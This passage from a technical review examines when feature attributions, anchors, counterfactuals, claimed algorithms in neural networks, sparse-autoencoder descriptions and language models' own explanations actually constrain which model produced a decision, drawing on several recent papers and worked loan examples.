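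The setting must also meet two conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside the interval the user is asking about, and the candidate class must be rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside that interval with simple straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

Under these conditions, specificity and sensitivity never add up to more than 1, whatever rule the user follows. The proof first shows that any behaviour inside the interval is compatible with any attribution. If a model depends on one feature, completeness makes that feature's attribution equal to f(x₀) minus the model's average output, and raising or lowering the model outside the interval can give that average any value. A model that rises inside the interval and one that falls there can therefore receive identical attributions, so no rule based on the attributions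 can distinguish them.

Han and colleagues had shown that local approximations must fail in some neighbourhood, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

Because the standard considers the worst case, no test can guarantee better results than guessing if even one model on each side shares an explanation. Otherwise, a perfect test exists, since the side a model is on can always be determined from its explanation. Models that share an explanation across sides may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study an average over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. They report that at x = 1 the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

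That range holds only under a condition on the baseline that the printed proposition omits. With n = 2 and a baseline whose mean is 0 and whose mean square is 0.6, the signs disagree about 30% of the time. If every baseline input is 0.9, which the proposition also allows, they disagree less than 1% of the time.

### Experiments on trained networks

A theorem about all models in a class could be irrelevant to the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three datasets of small images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples.

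To find the true answer, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output at 20 points. The first task was to say whether raising or lowering the feature gave the higher average output, and the second was to say whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They tried 40 thresholds for turning an attribution into an answer.

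SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data but also failed in many cases. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, so a slope was a better guide to the model's output on nearby inputs.

The image results are weaker evidence than the tabular ones, because each feature was a single pixel and people rarely use a saliency map to ask about one pixel. The tabular tasks resemble real uses. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility criteria for cancer trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean the criteria had no effect on overall survival. A value of zero does not support that inference, because a feature can have a large effect and still leave this particular output at the average.

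### How the two standards differ

Neither standard implies the other. The two income trees have only three leaves each, so they belong to a class of shallow trees over which SHAP is informative for large n. But the applicant still cannot learn from SHAP whether a higher income would help her. Bilodeau and colleagues also note that their theorem still holds when the steepness of the candidate models is limited. On a bounded input space, that limit is enough for uniform convergence, so SHAP again lowers the complexity without answering the question.

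SHAP is not informative over trees of unlimited depth, but it still lets the receiver test perfectly whether the model's average output is above 0.5 or below 0.3. The receiver gets this average by subtracting the Shapley values from the prediction.

The standards also seem to disagree about gradients. Bilodeau and colleagues state that, for any class of models that have a gradient at x₀, the gradient is always enough to tell whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. But the printed statement fixes the size of the change, δ, before the model is chosen. A function can therefore be flat at x₀ but rise steeply within δ of it, and have the same gradient at x₀ as a constant function. Gradients are uninformative over all differentiable functions for the same reason.

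The claim does hold if slopes change at a rate of at most β. The test is to tell whether the output changes by more than δε or by at most δε/2, where ε sets the sensitivity that matters. If δ is no larger than ε/(2β), the size of the slope at x₀ is enough to tell which is true. So gradients need a limit on β under both standards.

If a user can run the model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the feature many times and looking at the outputs. If the model's slopes are limited, the chance of missing a sensitive feature shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels that might contain a watermark by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If it can, about 20,000 queries will detect this more than 90% of the time, and the test never gives a false alarm. The number of queries needed grows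 exponentially with the number of features. A developer can run enough queries for a few features, but a refused applicant usually cannot query the lender's model at all.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a later result about retraining a model, proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the features are strongly correlated. ("Complete" here describes the ranking and is unrelated to the efficiency rule.) The four-line proof relies on the Rashomon property, the existence of equally good models that disagree. If two such models rank income and savings in opposite orders, one fixed ranking must be wrong about one of the models. The paper includes a computer-checked version of the proof.

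This kind of instability is a problem when using a ranking to learn about the data, but it is partly an advantage when using one to learn about a particular model. A ranking that stayed the same for every model with the same prediction would be trivial, because it could not rule out any of those models.

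## Rules and counterfactuals: one point against a whole region

Gradients and Shapley values assign numbers to features, and a reader has to work out what those numbers imply about anyone other than the applicant. Anchors and counterfactuals refer to other people directly. An anchor describes a group that includes the applicant and gives the share of that group that gets the same decision. A counterfactual describes one person, real or imaginary, who gets the opposite decision. Both depend only on the model's yes-or-no label, not on the score behind it.

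### Anchors

An anchor consists of a rule R and a number p. The rule sets limits on some of the features, such as "income below €40,000 and debts above €5,000". The inputs that satisfy it form a box, possibly unbounded in some directions, and x₀ must lie inside. Two probabilities describe the box:

coverage(R) = P(x satisfies R)

precision(R) = P(x has the same label as x₀, given that x satisfies R).

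The number p is the precision. Günther and colleagues call an anchor *perfect* if p = 1. A refused applicant who receives an anchor can exclude every candidate that refuses a different share of the people in the box.

Suppose the box covers 20% of all applicants and the precision is 95%. The lender then approves 5% of the people in the box, or 1% of all applicants, and the anchor does not specify which ones. Over trees of unlimited depth, this gap makes every imperfect anchor (with p strictly between 0 and 1) uninformative. As with Shapley values, a deep enough tree can fit any sample with tiny leaves and make up the total elsewhere. Out of 1,000 sampled applicants, about 200 fall into the box. Even if all 200 have the label +1, approving them in leaves that each hold a billionth of the population uses up only 0.00002% of the population, out of the 1% that the tree has to approve. The tree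 approves the rest of that 1% in parts of the box that contain neither x₀ nor any sampled applicant. It now fits all the labels and has a precision of exactly 95%, so F_explain has the maximum complexity of 1. (The published construction gives the sampled inputs outputs of f(x₀) or −f(x₀), which fit the labels fully only if f(x₀) is 1 or −1. Outputs of 1 and −1 with the same signs repair it.)

A weaker statement, such as "at least 95%", excludes fewer candidates and is therefore uninformative too.

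With shallow trees, the same kind of anchor can nearly reveal the model. Suppose a lender ranks applicants by income from 0 to 1 and uses a tree with a single split. It refuses an applicant at rank 0.3, which alone would allow the split to be almost anywhere. But the lender also reports that it refuses 75% of the people below rank 0.8, so the refused people below 0.8 make up 60% of the population. With only one split, the lender must refuse either everyone below rank 0.6 or everyone above rank 0.2.

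Günther and colleagues prove that anchors are informative over all trees of depth at most K once n is large enough. The proof uses the same argument as for Shapley values on shallow trees, but inside the box. Once a tree has used all its leaves to fit the sampled inputs, its values in the rest of the box are fixed, and for some samples the precision is wrong.

A perfect anchor with positive coverage is informative for every n, even over trees of unlimited depth. Suppose all the sampled inputs fall in the refused applicant's box and have the label +1. Some tree in F_predict scores 1, but no tree in F_explain scores above 0, because each must refuse almost everyone in the box.

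For this class the drop in complexity has a simple size. A deep enough tree in F_explain fits every sampled input outside the box and every one inside whose label is −1. For an input inside with the label +1, the best the tree can do is to output a negative number close to 0. That combination comes up with probability coverage/2 for each draw, so for every n

Rₙ(F_explain) = 1 − coverage/2.

With 20% coverage and 100% precision, the complexity falls from 1 to 0.9. With 99.99% precision, it does not fall at all. An applicant would hardly care about this difference in precision, and a provider who estimates precision by testing a sample of people from the box could easily miss it. So the two rules get different verdicts even though a reader learns almost the same thing from each.

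Günther and colleagues add that perfect anchors are informative "no matter what the underlying function class is". Their theorem covers only unlimited trees, and the broader claim is false. If a receiver already knows that a higher income never counts against anyone, and she sees the lender approve someone who earns €50,000, a perfect anchor for otherwise identical people who earn more is trivial for her, because she can already infer that the lender would approve them.

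### Weak counterfactuals

A *weak* counterfactual is any input x_C with a different label from x₀. It excludes exactly those candidates that give the two inputs the same label. A *strong* counterfactual is the nearest such input to x₀, and it excludes more. In practice, algorithms search near x₀, for instance by following the gradient, and return a close input with the other label. They do not guarantee that this input is the nearest, so their output is a weak counterfactual.

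In the loan example with sixteen rules, the weak counterfactual "With a job you would have got the loan" lowered the complexity, because a quarter of all applicants had both a job and savings. But if the inputs come from a continuous distribution, a random draw practically never equals x_C. Günther and colleagues show that weak counterfactuals are then uninformative over unlimited trees, all continuous functions and all differentiable functions, in each case with outputs between −1 and 1. Each of these classes can fit any labels on any finite number of distinct inputs, so it can still fit them when the counterfactual adds one more input.

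Actual records are discrete, since lenders store incomes in whole euros or cents. If every combination of recorded values can occur and any assignment of scores is a candidate, a weak counterfactual does lower the complexity. When n = 1, the reduction is half the probability of x_C. With ten independent features that each take 100 equally likely values, that is 5 × 10⁻²¹, so the counterfactual is technically non-trivial but the difference is negligible in practice.

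In a tree of limited depth, a counterfactual reduces the number of leaves free to fit other labels. A tree of depth 2 has four leaves. The prediction at x₀ fixes the output of one, so three are still free. All inputs in a leaf get the same output, so the counterfactual must fall in a different leaf from x₀, and only two are then free.

To see the effect, suppose the model uses only income. The lender refuses an applicant who earns €30,000, with a score of −0.5, and reports that it would approve her at €40,000. Now draw three people with these labels:

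| Income | Source of the label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | coin toss | +1 |
| €15,000 | coin toss | −1 |
| €25,000 | coin toss | +1 |
| €30,000 | prediction | refuse |
| €40,000 | counterfactual | grant |

Without the last row, a tree of depth 2 can split at €10,000, €20,000 and €27,500, so each of the four incomes has its own leaf and the score is 1. With the last row, the labels alternate across five incomes, but the tree has only four leaves. The highest possible score is then (1 + 1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.5, with the person who earns €25,000 in the applicant's leaf. With only two people in the sample, four leaves would be enough, so in this one-feature case the explanation first becomes informative at n = 3.

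The theorem covers all n ≥ 2ᴷ − 1 for trees of depth at most K. There are 2ᴷ − 1 free leaves after the prediction and 2ᴷ − 2 after the counterfactual. With several features, the proof places the sampled inputs on the opposite side of x₀ from x_C in every feature, so no split between sampled inputs can separate x₀ from x_C.

The other small class contains Lipschitz-continuous functions, whose output changes by at most L per unit of distance. Here Günther and colleagues assume that the receiver gets the value f(x_C) as well as its label. Suppose the score at €40,000 is 0.1 and no score can change by more than 0.02 per €1,000. Everyone who earns between €35,000 and €45,000 and is otherwise like the applicant then gets the loan too. In general, all inputs within |f(x_C)|/L of the counterfactual share its label. This region has positive probability, and if every sampled input falls into it with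 the opposite label, no candidate in F_explain can label any of them correctly. The constant function that always outputs f(x₀) is in F_predict and does better.

The proof needs the value at x_C to set the size of the region, but the verdict holds without it. If the receiver knows only that the lender would approve her at €40,000, she can infer that the score is at least 0 there and at least −0.02 within €1,000 of it. That excludes a candidate that gives everybody −0.05, and no remaining candidate does as well when all the sampled inputs fall in this range with the label −1. So the label is enough for a strict drop if f(x₀) is −0.05. But without the value, she cannot name any other income at which the lender would approve her, because the score at €40,000 might be only just above the threshold.

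### Strong counterfactuals and what the positive results share

A strong counterfactual guarantees that every input closer to x₀ than x_C has the same label as x₀. These inputs form a ball of positive probability, and the argument for perfect anchors applies to it unchanged. Günther and colleagues conclude that strong counterfactuals are informative for all n, even over unlimited trees and all continuous or differentiable functions.

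The drop in complexity comes from the distance to the counterfactual, x_C. If a lender withheld x_C and reported only the distance, the complexity over these large classes would still fall by the same amount, half the probability of the ball. The applicant would know that no change smaller than that distance could help her, but she wouldn't know what change to make.

The ball may also contain very few people. If features are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the probability that a person falls inside a ball of radius 0.1 that does not touch the edges is 20% with one feature and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with ten.

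Some methods look for counterfactuals that reverse the decision with the smallest possible change to a single feature. This guarantees that no smaller change to any one feature would reverse it. With two or more features, the guarantee covers only inputs on lines through x₀, which have probability zero under a continuous distribution. Günther and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that their results for weak counterfactuals also hold for these counterfactuals.

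| Explanation | What the receiver can exclude | Trees of unlimited depth | Trees of depth at most K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect anchor | Candidates with a different precision in the box | Not informative | Informative for large n |
| Perfect anchor | Candidates that give part of the box the other label | Informative for every n | Informative for large n |
| Weak counterfactual | Candidates that give x_C the same label as x₀ | Not informative | Informative for n ≥ 2ᴷ − 1 |
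| Strong counterfactual | The same, and candidates with another label nearer to x₀ | Informative for every n | Informative for n ≥ 2ᴷ − 1 |

(The last entry follows from the one above it, because a strong counterfactual excludes every candidate that the same input excludes as a weak one.)

Günther and colleagues are too loose when they conclude that an explanation can become informative if it makes a statement about a set of positive probability. An imperfect anchor makes such a statement, and so does SHAP, through the model's average, but over very flexible classes both still let the model choose who gets which label as long as the total is right. A perfect anchor or a strong counterfactual fixes the label of practically everyone in the region. If an excluded model approves some of these people, a change too small for the sample to detect cannot make it fit the explanation, as it could after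 a gradient or a weak counterfactual. In a restricted class, the receiver can extend the statement about one input to a region herself, using the limit L or the limited number of leaves.

### An applicant who asks about one input

One objection to the result for weak counterfactuals is that an explanation can count as uninformative and still tell the recipient all she wanted to know. Günther and colleagues, in their later paper on explanation cards, describe a bank that refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She can now rule out every model that would have refused the same person with $14,000. Over unlimited trees, however, the explanation is uninformative, because a random draw never produces exactly that person.

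In their 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues reply to critics who want an explanation to concern only the decision at hand. They consider it very hard, perhaps impossible, to judge explanation algorithms formally if each explanation concerns only its own decision. They want to judge a whole algorithm, and the obvious way to do that is to compare its explanations for many inputs.

This doesn't answer the applicant's objection. The definition still applies to one explanation of one model at one input, and the researchers leave the extension to many explanations for future work. She also doesn't want her explanation to stand alone. She asks how the model treats a particular input other than her own, and gets a complete and correct answer. The complexity stays the same only because she chose the input, whereas the definition uses randomly drawn inputs.

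The paper on explanation cards suggests a better defence, which is that people rarely end up exactly at the counterfactual. The applicant might raise her income to $55,000 and save $5,000 a year, so that she has the $14,000 after two years. She then reapplies as a 34-year-old with a higher income, and the counterfactual concerned a 32-year-old who earns $50,000. Her plan rests on assumptions that Günther and colleagues spell out: more income or savings will not hurt her, and small changes in other features, such as her age, will not matter. She may also assume that the bank would advise similar applicants to do much the same. None of this follows from a weak counterfactual. They illustrate the danger with a random forest for which someone who follows the advice and then works even longer hours drops back into the negative class. (They later turned these assumptions into formal conditions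 that a provider can check.)

The defence works for anyone who treats the counterfactual as advice, but not if the applicant can reach x_C exactly. Suppose she had $14,000 in her account all along and the bank recorded the wrong figure. Her corrected application is then exactly x_C, so she knows how the model will decide it. "Uninformative" here means that she can infer nothing certain about other inputs chosen at random, so a counterfactual can be uninformative and still fully answer her question.

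### Checking explanations by pooling them

Everything so far assumes that the explanation is correct. If the bank made up the figure of $14,000, the applicant will rule out the wrong models. She could test the figure by reapplying. A group of applicants could also try to detect false explanations by comparing their letters, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows how many letters they would need.

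In this setting, the explanation for a person x consists of a region around x and a simple classifier meant to imitate f in that region. For an anchor, the region is the box, and the classifier gives everyone in it the same label. For gradients and LIME, the region is a small ball and the classifier is linear. Shapley values do not fit this format, because it is unclear which region they would describe.

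The *local loss* is the share of people in the region whom the simple classifier and f label differently. For an anchor, it is one minus the precision. The auditor chooses a threshold γ, such as 10%, and wants to know what share of the population receives explanations with a local loss of at least γ. She sees the decisions and explanations for n randomly drawn people, but she can't choose the inputs or inspect the model.

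What matters most is the size of the regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the *locality* λ as the smallest probability of any region the explainer returns. Their auditing procedure takes one part of the sample and uses the people in the other part to check its explanations. Apart from constants and logarithms, it needs

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

people, where ε₂ is the error allowed in the estimated share and ε₁ is the relative leeway in the threshold γ. If γ, ε₁ and ε₂ are all 0.1 and every region contains at least a tenth of the population, this comes to about 100,000 people. If the smallest region contains a billionth of the population, it comes to 10¹³.

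No cleverer auditor can avoid the dependence on λ. For tolerances below 1/48, a threshold below 1/3 and small enough λ, every auditor fails with probability at least 1/3 on some model and explainer if

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where ε is the larger of the two tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small ε, this is roughly proportional to 1/λ. The result holds for any data distribution that meets a mild condition, and the explanations can be as simple as boxes with one label each.

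The proof shows that an auditor with only a few sampled people in each region cannot always make up for this by combining evidence from many regions. For example, suppose that in one case the explanations are wrong for 10% of the people in half of the regions and for 30% in the other half, while in a second case they are wrong for 20% in every region. With a threshold of 25%, half of the explanations are unacceptable in the first case and none in the second. But an auditor who sees one person per region finds 20% errors in both cases. To tell them apart, she needs two people from the same region, because the explanations are wrong for both people 5% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct longer lists of error rates that have the same average and the same average square, cube and so on. The auditor then needs many people from the same region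 before the data contain any information about which list is the true one, and the number she needs grows as the tolerances shrink.

The explainer in this proof does not use the model. It divides the population into fixed boxes and, for every person, returns the box containing them with the label +1. Its explanations are therefore all trivial, and the auditor still cannot estimate how often they are badly wrong.

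Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove a result about the size of these regions for data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere one label and the other two the opposite label. For a point on the outer sphere, any explanation that consists of a ball and a linear classifier either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers a region with a probability of at most 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that probability is less than one in a billion.

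They expect saliency maps to behave similarly, because each map is so specific to one image that the linear classifier it implies would hardly work on another. But they did not measure λ for any method in use, so the claim that it is often prohibitively small rests on the constructed example and this argument. They accept that anchors can be useful and auditable for tables with few features.

An explanation can thus be informative and still impossible to check from pooled records. A perfect anchor that covers a billionth of the population lowers the complexity over unlimited trees by half a billionth, which is enough to count as informative under the definition. But an auditor would need about a billion random applicants to expect one in the box. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot audit explanations in complex, high-dimensional settings, and that an auditor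 needs more access to the model.

### Can several uninformative explanations be informative together?

Günther and colleagues make the general claim that uninformative explanations remain uninformative together, however many there are. A toy case with two candidates that differ at an isolated input has already refuted this. The claim also fails for anchors over trees of unlimited depth, one of the rich classes in their theorems.

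Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who earns €35,000 and gives her two anchors. It refuses 75% of people who earn less than €40,000 and 50% of those who earn between €30,000 and €40,000. She also knows that half of the people who earn less than €40,000 earn less than €30,000. Out of 100 people who earn less than €40,000, the lender refuses 75. It refuses 25 of the 50 who earn between €30,000 and €40,000, so it must refuse all 50 who earn less than €30,000.

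Each anchor is imperfect, so it is uninformative on its own. But together the anchors guarantee the decision for almost everyone who earns less than €30,000, just as a perfect anchor would. If those people make up 20% of applicants, the complexity falls from 1 to 0.9.

Günther and colleagues do not prove their claim. For each anchor, they prove that the models compatible with it can still fit any labels on a random sample, but it does not follow that the models compatible with both anchors can.

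The claim holds for weak counterfactuals over the large classes, because m counterfactuals add only m inputs to fit. It also holds for gradients at m different inputs over all differentiable functions, if no output is 1 or −1, because one can alter a candidate near each of those inputs without affecting the sample. It fails for anchors because they report shares of overlapping groups, and a reader can subtract one share from another.

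Where the claim does hold, it shows how little credit the definition gives to evidence from samples. By the same reasoning as for counterfactuals, a list of a million of the lender's decisions is uninformative over unlimited trees, because for any labels on the next sample, some tree fits both those labels and the whole list. But if the million applicants were drawn at random and a tenth of them fall into an anchor's box, an auditor can estimate the anchor's precision to within about 0.3 percentage points with 95% confidence, without assuming anything about the model. The definition doesn't count this estimate because it has a small chance of being wrong, and F_explain leaves out only the models that the evidence excludes with certainty.

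## Language models: a claimed algorithm and the model's own account

The methods so far all start from a trained model and a row of features. Explanations of language models often take other forms. Researchers look inside the network and claim that it carries out a particular algorithm. Users ask the model why it gave an answer, and it writes a reason.

The test for triviality can help with both, but applying it to language models extends it beyond its original scope. Günther and colleagues restrict their definitions to tabular data and post-hoc methods, and they treat the study of a network's inner workings as a separate field. Any conclusion below that applies F_predict and F_explain to a language model goes beyond what Günther and colleagues or the researchers who ran the experiments claimed.

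A claimed algorithm may fail to rule out any network that gives the right answers. A written reason can have the opposite problem, because its exact words fit almost no network except the one that produced them.

### What it means for a network to implement an algorithm

Suppose a network receives four short lists of numbers, x₁ to x₄. It should answer "true" if the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) both match or both fail to match, and "false" otherwise. One algorithm for this task checks the first pair, checks the second pair and compares the two results. Another checks the first pair, then does everything else in one step. The two algorithms always give the same answers, so nobody can tell from the answers which one a network uses.

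*Causal abstraction* is a framework for answering this question by interfering with the calculation:

1. Run the algorithm on a base input in which both pairs match. The answer is "true".
2. Run it on a second input in which the first pair does not match, and record that intermediate result.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the intermediate result for the first pair with the recorded one. The two results now differ, so the answer is "false".
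4. Do the same in the network. Record the activations (the numbers its neurons compute) that supposedly hold the result for the first pair in the second input, and insert them into the run on the base input. If the network implements the algorithm, its answer should also change to "false".

The share of such swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

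Networks rarely keep one intermediate result in one neuron, so researchers first translate the activations into other coordinates. An *alignment map* φ turns a layer's activations h into an equal number of new variables, and its inverse φ⁻¹ turns them back. The researcher calculates φ(h), swaps the variables assigned to the intermediate result, applies φ⁻¹ and lets the network finish. In practice, a computer adjusts φ repeatedly to make the network's answers after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible.

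Most work of this kind uses only linear maps, which rotate or reflect the space of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the maps to be linear.

### Any algorithm fits, if the map can be anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, a suitable map always exists under five assumptions:

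- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- From every layer, the rest of the network can still produce every possible answer, given the right activations.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to assign each step of the algorithm to a place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
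- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable. They prove that a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, practically always satisfies the second assumption before training, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail in theory, because some language models can never produce some words in their vocabulary, but this seems rare in practice.

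Under the theorem, any network maps to any algorithm that solves the same task and fits into the network. They summarise this more loosely as any network mapping to any algorithm.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. There are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so φ can give each input its own code number in each new variable. Each variable alone then identifies the whole input, so anyone who knows the algorithm can compute any intermediate result from that variable.

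Swapping a variable produces a combination of codes that no ordinary input produces. Suppose there are 1,000 possible sentences and the algorithm has one intermediate step. The swapped variable contains the code of one sentence and the other variables contain the code of another, so there are 1,000,000 combinations. In 1,000 of them the two sentences are the same, and φ⁻¹ has to return the network's ordinary activations. For each of the other 999,000, the proof takes the answer the algorithm would give after the swap and defines φ⁻¹ to return some unused activations from which the network gives that answer.

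The map therefore contains the algorithm as a kind of lookup table. The network only has to encode which sentence it received and be able to produce each answer.

### What the claim excludes

For this test, each candidate must be a network with all its weights specified, because two networks can compute the same function f in different ways. The claim "this network implements algorithm A" implies that the network gives the same answers as A and that it reaches them through the same steps. The first implication can exclude many candidates, but a researcher can check it by running the network, without looking inside.

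To isolate the second part, let F_predict be the set of networks that solve the task, and let V(N) be the set of algorithms for which network N has an alignment map. Suppose every candidate network satisfies the other four assumptions. Then, by the theorem, any algorithm for the task that fits into all the candidates is in V(N) for every N in F_predict. F_explain therefore equals F_predict, and the claim about the steps is trivial. The claim could still exclude a candidate that breaks an assumption, such as a network that discards part of the input in its first layer.

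A researcher could try to avoid this by publishing the map φ along with the algorithm A. The claim that φ aligns this network with A is non-trivial because it is false for most other networks, but it excludes too much. If someone renumbers the neurons in a layer and adjusts the connections to match, the resulting network still implements A in the same way, yet the claim excludes it because φ no longer fits.

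### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity on real networks. One task was to complete a sentence that introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, then answers B for ABAB and A for ABBA.

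They tested this algorithm on Pythia, a family of language models with public weights from many stages of training. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest sizes learned the task. With non-linear maps, the researchers could align the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for every size before training, when the weights were random, but worse for the two smallest models after training.

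The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task only around training step 3,000. The most complex map, which had eight layers, reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including the start. On the task with matching pairs, a small network with random weights reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

A map can make up for only some of a network's failures. If someone swaps in activations from the base input itself, φ⁻¹ restores the original activations, and the network gives its usual answer. An untrained network can therefore score 100% only if the test contains no such swap on an input the network gets wrong.

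Untrained networks also do not solve the task, so they violate the fifth assumption and are not in F_predict. The experiment therefore covers networks that the theorem excludes. It also shows that ordinary training methods can find maps that perform most of an algorithm's computation and succeed on test examples they were not trained on.

### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. If V(N) contains only the algorithms for which a linear map exists, the claim can rule out some networks. In the experiment with the largest Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance on the task. Requiring a good linear alignment would therefore have excluded the untrained network.

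However, a linear map can miss an algorithm that the network does implement if the network stores intermediate results in a non-linear form. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks do this, including recurrent networks when they store sequences. In their own experiment with matching pairs, linear maps worked well in the early layers but much worse in the third, while non-linear maps were nearly perfect in all three. The accuracy figures cannot show whether the third layer still held the intermediate results in a form that linear maps could not capture, or whether the non-linear map computed them itself.

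Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards linear maps for the sentence task but admit they cannot justify this preference formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's accuracy, which suggests they too may learn part of the task. They advise deciding case by case. Researchers had the same argument earlier, and never resolved it, about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations.

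Testing the map on new kinds of input is another safeguard. When the researchers trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low, so the map had apparently learned something about particular names.

Limited capacity also excludes some alignments in practice. For the matching pairs, a third algorithm copies x₁ and then computes the answer in one step. The non-linear maps reached only about 50% accuracy for it. Accuracy on the training examples themselves exceeded 99% with 1,000 examples but stayed at or below 55% with 1.28 million. A map of that size could memorise the small set but not the large one. A bigger map might have succeeded, so the result depends on a size limit that the researchers did not choose for theoretical reasons.

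Whether a claim about an algorithm is trivial thus depends on the class of permitted maps as well as on F.

### Random networks as a control for sparse autoencoders

Random networks have also served as a check on sparse autoencoders, one of the most popular tools for looking inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to reconstruct the activations of one layer. It has many hidden units, called latents, but only a few can be active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one recognisable concept.

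Since there can be tens of thousands of latents, researchers usually have another language model describe them. This model receives passages in which a latent is active and writes a description of the latent. To score the description, researchers give a language model passages with some words marked and have it predict, from the description alone, whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent. If the predictions are accurate, the latent counts as interpretable.

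Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They adapted the 2018 saliency-map test and compared each trained model with several random versions. In one, they replaced all weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. In another, they kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words at the input) and randomised the rest. In a third, they used the weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise for every word, so that no word had a consistent representation.

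The researchers trained the autoencoders on 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), with 32 latents active at a time, and scored 100 latents from each. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. The gap was wider for the smallest model. Standard measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs the activations were also often similar for trained and random networks. A subset of experiments with a billion tokens gave similar results.

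The latents differed between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it stayed low, because many latents responded only to one or a few tokens. Such a latent is easy to describe ("active on the word 'mango'"), and the description may be true of the random network. The description earns a high score even though it reflects nothing the network learned in training.

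A high average score therefore does not rule out a network that has learned nothing. As with the saliency maps, even passing the control would prove little, because nobody suspects that a model that writes coherent paragraphs has random weights.

The result does not hold in every setting. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which the same kind of score clearly separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones, and a chess study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language may be a special case, because most words and concepts are rare and a random network largely preserves this pattern. They recommend routinely checking results against random baselines and measuring how abstract the latents are.

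### The model's own words

A language model can also explain its own predictions. For example, it might predict that an employee will soon leave her company and give the reason, "She has been there for only a short time."

If the explanation is the model's exact words, it easily counts as non-trivial. Most models that make the same prediction would have worded the reason differently, so F_explain is much smaller than F_predict. The lender's catalogue number excluded every rule but one, which determined all the lender's decisions. The exact wording may exclude nearly as many candidates without determining anything else the model does, because for almost any excluded model, one can construct a copy that writes this sentence about this employee and otherwise behaves exactly as before.

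Even this easily achieved form of non-triviality depends on what counts as the prediction and how the model selects its words. If the prediction includes the written reason as well as the answer, every model in F_predict produced the same sentence, so the explanation is trivial because it only repeats the output. Language models also usually draw each token at random, and the standard formula gives every token a probability above zero. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens, every model could have produced the sentence. The sentence is then trivial if any text that a model could have produced counts as valid for it.

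The text is more useful when read as a statement about the model. "She has been there for only a short time" suggests that the model might have answered differently if she had been there for ten years. The explanation would then exclude candidate models that ignore length of service. But the sentence leaves open how long would be enough, and whether a high salary would have outweighed a short stay. Experiments are needed to find out what a reader can infer from it.

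### Predicting the answer to a changed question

*Counterfactual simulatability* is a measure of whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answer to a changed input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the procedure in two phases. The observer P first sees the original input x, the model's answer y and the changed input x′, and predicts the new answer. P then makes a second prediction with the explanation e as well:

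without explanation: P(x, y, x′)

with explanation: P(x, y, e, x′).

The phases correspond to the two sets in the test for triviality. In the first phase, the observer knows what defines F_predict, and in the second, she also knows what defines F_explain. Some earlier studies measured only how often observers were right when they had the explanation, which credits the explanation with everything they could have worked out from the answer alone.

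Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this comparison in an experiment. They turned seven datasets into short descriptions of people or situations, each with a yes-or-no style question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave or whom a car should hit. For each of 7,000 descriptions, the changed input was a similar description from the same dataset. In six of the datasets, the two descriptions differed in at most two features. Using real cases avoids the nonsensical combinations of features that can arise when a program edits a description.

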